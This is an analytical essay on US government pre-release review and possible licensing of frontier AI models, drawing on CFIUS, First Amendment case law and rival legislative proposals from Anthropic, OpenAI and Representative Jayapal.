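OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to CAISI, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. These five train most of the strongest American models, so the first premise is largely true. The main gap is Meta, which has no known agreement with CAISI. Meta is not entirely outside the system, though, because the White House invited its staff, along with those of Nvidia and other companies, to a briefing on its new framework, according to Techdirt.

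The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. A licence can have exemptions and still be a licence, but this exemption would let a developer avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a month of testing, but a company that already planned to publish the weights would face no review.

CAISI could be a gatekeeper even with a budget of only $10 million a year. Its size limits how well it can test, but has little to do with whether developers wait for it. Only a few companies release frontier models, and under the June executive order the much larger NSA decides which models count as dangerously capable at hacking. The small budget is a better argument against making the review compulsory, because overworked testers would pass models they had barely examined if they had a deadline, and would keep developers waiting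 if they didn't.

### Whether the government can halt a release

The law firm Alston & Bird reads the June order as expressly voluntary, citing its clause disclaiming any power to require licences. That reading is accurate, but the government didn't need the order to stop Fable 5. *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (Brown, 2026) argues that the clause "means nothing" if models released without clearance can face severe restrictions whenever officials are alarmed. Developers are in a worse position than this argument suggests, because Fable 5 had been through the government testing available at the time. Brown cites an Axios report that Anthropic notified the government several times before the launch and that the government did not object.

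Courts offer some protection, but it may come too late. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic waited four weeks for a first injunction and more than six months for the appeals court in Washington to rule. The company released Fable 5.1 12 weeks after Fable 5, so a model could be out of date before its developer won a case.

A developer that challenges an export order faces another obstacle, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control act from the usual rules on suing federal agencies. The developer would have to show that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Showing that officials had judged the risk badly would not be enough.

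The threat of a lawsuit may still restrain officials who know their legal authority is weak. Lutnick withdrew the Fable order a week after one of Anthropic's customers sued, although talks with the company were already under way and may fully explain his decision.

### What refusal has cost so far

A commentary on the legal website Mondaq says that joining the White House framework may become nearly mandatory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Ropes & Gray adds that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become the standard of care that others expect. The firm cites California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state as an example, because rules written for one purpose can quickly shape a whole market.

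These are predictions by lawyers who advise companies to be careful. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* points out that the order contains no binding commitments, so companies can choose when to take part. Anthropic's losses also don't show what happens to a company that refuses a test. The Pentagon punished the company for refusing contract terms, and the Commerce Department restricted a model that Anthropic had let the government examine. There are no reports that Meta has suffered for having no agreement with CAISI.

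The best evidence for a penalty is an official's remark, which Transformer quotes from Axios. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. If officials asked before the launch, Anthropic refused to wait and lost both models within days. But such a request is hard to reconcile with the report that the government did not object beforehand. The official may have meant the ultimatum of 12 June, when Fable 5 was already on sale.

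The third premise is therefore plausible but unproven for testing itself. A sensible developer would still worry, because it can't know whether officials would treat it as they treated Anthropic if it politely refused. Fear of punishment can make a company comply even if the government never intended to punish it.

### How filing hardened in foreign investment

A voluntary review has already become partly compulsory in another field. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, examines foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. Since 1988 the president has been able to block or undo such deals. Even so, companies could generally choose whether to notify the committee until Congress changed the law in 2018, according to the law firm Cooley (2020).

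Many companies filed anyway because clearance protected them. The law firm Pearl Cohen explains that if the buyer and seller don't file, the committee can open a review at any time after the deal closes, however small the deal. If the committee clears the deal, they get a "safe harbour" from later review, which they can lose by giving false information or by breaking an agreement with the committee to reduce a risk.

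The Ralls case shows the danger of closing a deal before the government clears it. In 2012 Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a US Navy site without clearance, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but by then the company had been fighting over the projects for two years.

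The value of filing to a buyer is roughly

(p − q) × L,

where p is the chance that the government will undo the deal if the buyer doesn't file, q is the chance that it will do so after clearance, and L is the buyer's loss. Suppose a forced sale would cost $200 million and has a 5% chance of happening. If clearance reduces that chance to almost zero, filing is worth about $10 million, far more than the cost of preparing the documents for most deals. A company can therefore decide to file even if nobody has threatened it.

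The 2018 law then made filing compulsory for some deals, including certain investments in businesses with critical technology. Companies that fail to file can be fined up to the full value of the deal, according to Cooley. Congress also made filing easier with a short form of about five pages, described in a Treasury rule published on GovInfo. Even so, few deals require a filing, and the committee can review many more that don't, according to Heifetz and Grotto's guide to CFIUS.

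The scope of the review grew as well. Floyd (2025) describes how the government's idea of national security in this field has expanded to include food, water, healthcare, the media and AI. AI testing could expand in a similar way. The June framework covers only hacking, but once agencies have a routine for reviewing models before release, adding biology to it would be much easier than setting up a second system.

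### Whether a test protects the developer

Under the CFIUS formula, AI testing also lacks public evidence that it makes the government less likely to force a model offline. Here p is the chance that the government will force an untested model offline, and q is the same chance for a tested one. CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations, and the government is known to have forced only Anthropic's two models offline, so q appears to be low. But the government is not known to have forced any untested American model offline either.

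Developers therefore have different reasons to take part from foreign investors, who file mainly because clearance makes them safer. Developers get expert help in finding flaws, and perhaps some goodwill. They may also fear that refusing would make officials suspicious and put them at greater risk.

An approval that the government can ignore three days later is a weak licence, even though ordinary licences can also be revoked. Regulators can withdraw an approved drug when new evidence shows that it is dangerous, but the holder of the approval normally gets notice and a chance to respond, and knows what kind of evidence would justify the withdrawal. By contrast, Anthropic had 90 minutes and no agreed scale for judging the jailbreak.

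Permanent protection would be a mistake for AI models because people keep finding new ways to misuse them. CFIUS can study the buyer, the business and the contract, which mostly stay the same after the deal closes. But a jailbreak discovered after testing could reveal abilities that no tester saw. A sensible safe harbour would therefore protect a tested model unless the developer had hidden something or new evidence showed a much greater danger. It would be hard to define "much greater" precisely enough to stop officials from withdrawing protection over every minor jailbreak.

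Anthropic, itself an AI developer, proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that complying with a federal testing system should not give developers immunity under state law. Someone harmed by a tested model could still sue.

### Informal pressure and the First Amendment

The US Constitution limits how far officials can use requests and hints to make people comply. The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the list. The distributor stopped selling the books, even to adults.

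The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, and Rhode Island argued that it merely gave advice. The Supreme Court still ruled against the commission. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) explains that official pressure can be unconstitutional even if it comes from a body with no power to enforce its wishes. The article quotes the court's statement that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

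This is a good answer to the White House official who insisted that OpenAI needed no permission to release GPT-5.6, because the Rhode Island distributor didn't need permission either. The issue is whether a reasonable company would have taken the request as a threat, and officials made their request to OpenAI less than two weeks after the order against Fable 5.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their links with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped covering gun organisations. The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they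 may not threaten legal action to suppress its views.

Lakier writes in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) that lower courts have been deeply divided over which official actions amount to informal censorship. She thinks *Vullo* should end the division. So far the ruling has helped the NRA itself little. Kruzel reported for Reuters that an appeals court gave Vullo immunity because the law had not been "clearly established" when she acted. The Supreme Court declined to take the case again on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. This immunity protects officials from paying damages, but a court can still order them to stop.

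Both precedents are about speech, which limits their use for AI. Officials in Rhode Island disliked certain books and officials in New York disliked the NRA's politics, but the request to OpenAI concerned a model's hacking abilities. A judge could well regard a short delay for that reason as a product safety measure. OpenAI might then argue that officials had no statutory power to impose a delay, but that is a different complaint from censorship. Officials would reply that they had only asked OpenAI to delay.

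The precedents would apply much more directly if officials used the review to influence what a model says about politics. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025), two First Amendment experts say that *Vullo* gives AI companies solid protection against that kind of pressure. Conner fears that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. There is no evidence that it has, but private negotiations over a launch would give it an easy opportunity. The free-speech group FIRE proposes a law that would make federal officials disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content. That would help expose political demands, though officials might argue that the law doesn't cover a request to delay a model for security reasons.

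Someone other than the developer could sue. In *Bantam Books*, the police had visited a distributor, but publishers brought the case, and the NRA sued over pressure that Vullo had put on its insurers. A customer who lost access to a model might do the same, but would have to prove that officials caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue because they had not shown clearly enough that officials caused platforms to restrict their posts. OpenAI's public statement that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request would help a plaintiff, but the company also cited its own uncertainty about the model.

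### Export licences for code

The *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s is closer to the Fable order because it involved a formal licence for software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department told him Snuffle counted as a munition and he would need an export licence. He exchanged letters with officials without finding out exactly what the rules covered, and then sued.

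A federal judge ruled in 1996 that Snuffle's source code was speech. She later struck down the encryption licensing rules as a prior restraint, a system that stops people from speaking until officials approve. Courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, such as clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. The encryption rules lacked these safeguards. A panel of the federal appeals court agreed in 1999, but the full court decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and the case ended without a final appeals ruling.

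EFF, the digital-rights group that supported Bernstein's challenge, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns. The comparison fits the Fable order's procedure very well, because Lutnick's letter contained no clear criteria, set no deadline for a licence decision and gave Anthropic no hearing before a judge. If a court had treated access to Fable 5 as speech, the government would have found the order very hard to defend.

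Whether access to a model is speech is much less certain. The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas. Different parts of an AI system resemble Snuffle to different degrees:

| What the government restricts | Similarity to *Bernstein* |
|---|---|
| A paper explaining how a model works | Very close, since Bernstein also wanted to publish a paper |
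| The source code used to train or run a model | Close, since programmers can read it |
| Published model weights | Weaker, since they are billions of numbers that people can't read as code |
| Access to a model on the developer's servers | Weak for the model itself, but users do read its answers |

Fable 5 belongs in the last row. Anthropic published neither the model's code nor its weights, so the company's best speech argument would concern the model's answers. An answer about history is clearly information, and the order blocked such answers along with dangerous ones. Working attack code is harder to defend as speech because it can break into a computer without anyone reading it. A narrower order restricting only hacking would stand a better chance in court.

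EFF accepts that the real cyber risks of advanced AI may justify limited, rational and even-handed rules, and it doesn't claim that the Constitution rules out all regulation. Congress would also have to draft a testing law carefully. According to the Institute for Law & AI, laws that make developers publish information about their systems can face First Amendment challenges too, because they compel a company to speak.

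### Who wants a power to block models

Anthropic is the most prominent developer asking for legal authority to block dangerous releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for that authority and for compulsory testing on 10 June 2026, two days before the export-control order. He wanted the tests to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and the automation of AI research, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. The company compared its plan to aviation safety. It also proposed fines based on a developer's global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

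Anthropic's draft bill, which it had shared with members of Congress by early November, is much more cautious. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model. Developers could release models without permission, so the bill would create a power to stop models rather than a licence. It would also give developers something like the CFIUS safe harbour, since they would deal with only one agency. The June shutdown is a likely reason for the caution, though Baker Botts don't make that connection.

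OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, is milder. An outside evaluator would assess models but could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on does not yet exist, including agreed thresholds and the bodies that would assess the models.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants a true licence. Under the framework she released on 1 October, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and get federal approval for high-risk systems before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI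 company", so it is unclear which companies would need a charter. Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | The government, after an outside assessment | Four kinds of risk |
| Anthropic, November | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of a disaster |
| OpenAI, June | Nobody, on the evaluator's findings alone | The evaluator has no power to block |
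| Jayapal | Federal authorities, before release | Only high-risk systems need approval |
| Conner | The executive branch, temporarily | Disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress |

The main argument for compulsory review is public safety. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary scheme can't bind the developers who most need it, such as a reckless company or one that stops cooperating. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, had suggested in the spring that the government vet models "just like an FDA drug". The article accepts that AI is harder to test than a drug, but argues that hacking is a good place to start testing because an attack on software either works or doesn't.

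That is right about a single attack but too optimistic about a pass mark, because UK AISI's hacking scores for the same Claude model differed between its two rounds of tests in 2024. A regulator would also have to decide how many successful attacks to allow, which depends on how much risk the public will accept.

Equal treatment is another reason for legislation. EFF objects that the government put export controls on Anthropic's models but not on others with similar hacking abilities. A law could apply the same test to every developer above a certain size. It could also make the rules more predictable for companies, which spend heavily on a model before they can sell it. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government relies on emergency controls and private pressure because it lacks a standard process. If officials could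 choose a milder remedy, such as switching off one capability, they would have less reason to withdraw a whole model.

### Who opposes licensing, and the replies

Some critics doubt that controls on models can work. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, because both are hard to contain and easy to adapt. The comparison is persuasive for open-weight models, but less so for closed ones such as Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off within hours of the order. If rivals catch up within a few months, a licence would provide only that much delay, which may still be long enough to repair a lot of software.

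Controls can also drive customers to other suppliers. After the Fable order, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Both companies had a commercial interest in saying this, but a foreign hospital or bank has good reason to avoid a product that Washington can switch off overnight. A law with fixed criteria would make a sudden cutoff less likely, but foreign customers would still depend on American consent.

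The cost of compliance is a bigger risk for smaller developers. A large company can afford lawyers, secure computers and staff with security clearances, whereas a start-up may run out of money while it waits for approval. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position. Anthropic can fairly reply that its rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The objection applies more strongly to Jayapal's plan, under which even small AI companies would need a charter.

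The current informal system favours large companies too, because a small company that wasn't invited to the White House briefing has no written rules to consult. Published rules would at least let a new competitor work out what it needed to do.

Exempting small developers doesn't prevent capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The leading companies employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, so those companies will influence the tests under almost any system. A regulator could limit that influence by publishing its methods where possible and paying evaluators itself, so they don't depend on the companies they assess.

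The hardest objection to answer is that a president could use the power to block models for political ends. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the Fable order "truly outrageous", although he also blamed Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls. Brown thinks it naive to expect Congress to write neutral rules, because any president with this power will be tempted to use it politically. Conner shares the fear, and imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. But he wants Congress to set limits, because the executive branch is already exercising the power without them.

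Conner has the better argument as long as the government can still use export controls against models, because voting down a licensing bill would leave those controls in place. But Brown's objection applies to a law that adds a new power and leaves the old ones untouched, since a hostile administration could then choose whichever power had the weakest safeguards. Anthropic's draft bill deals with this by barring other agencies from suspending a model.

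AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had no consensus on which ideas to put into law, or whether federal rules should override state ones. Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry and prefers companies to police themselves. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, was more hopeful than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states had begun to pass their own laws.
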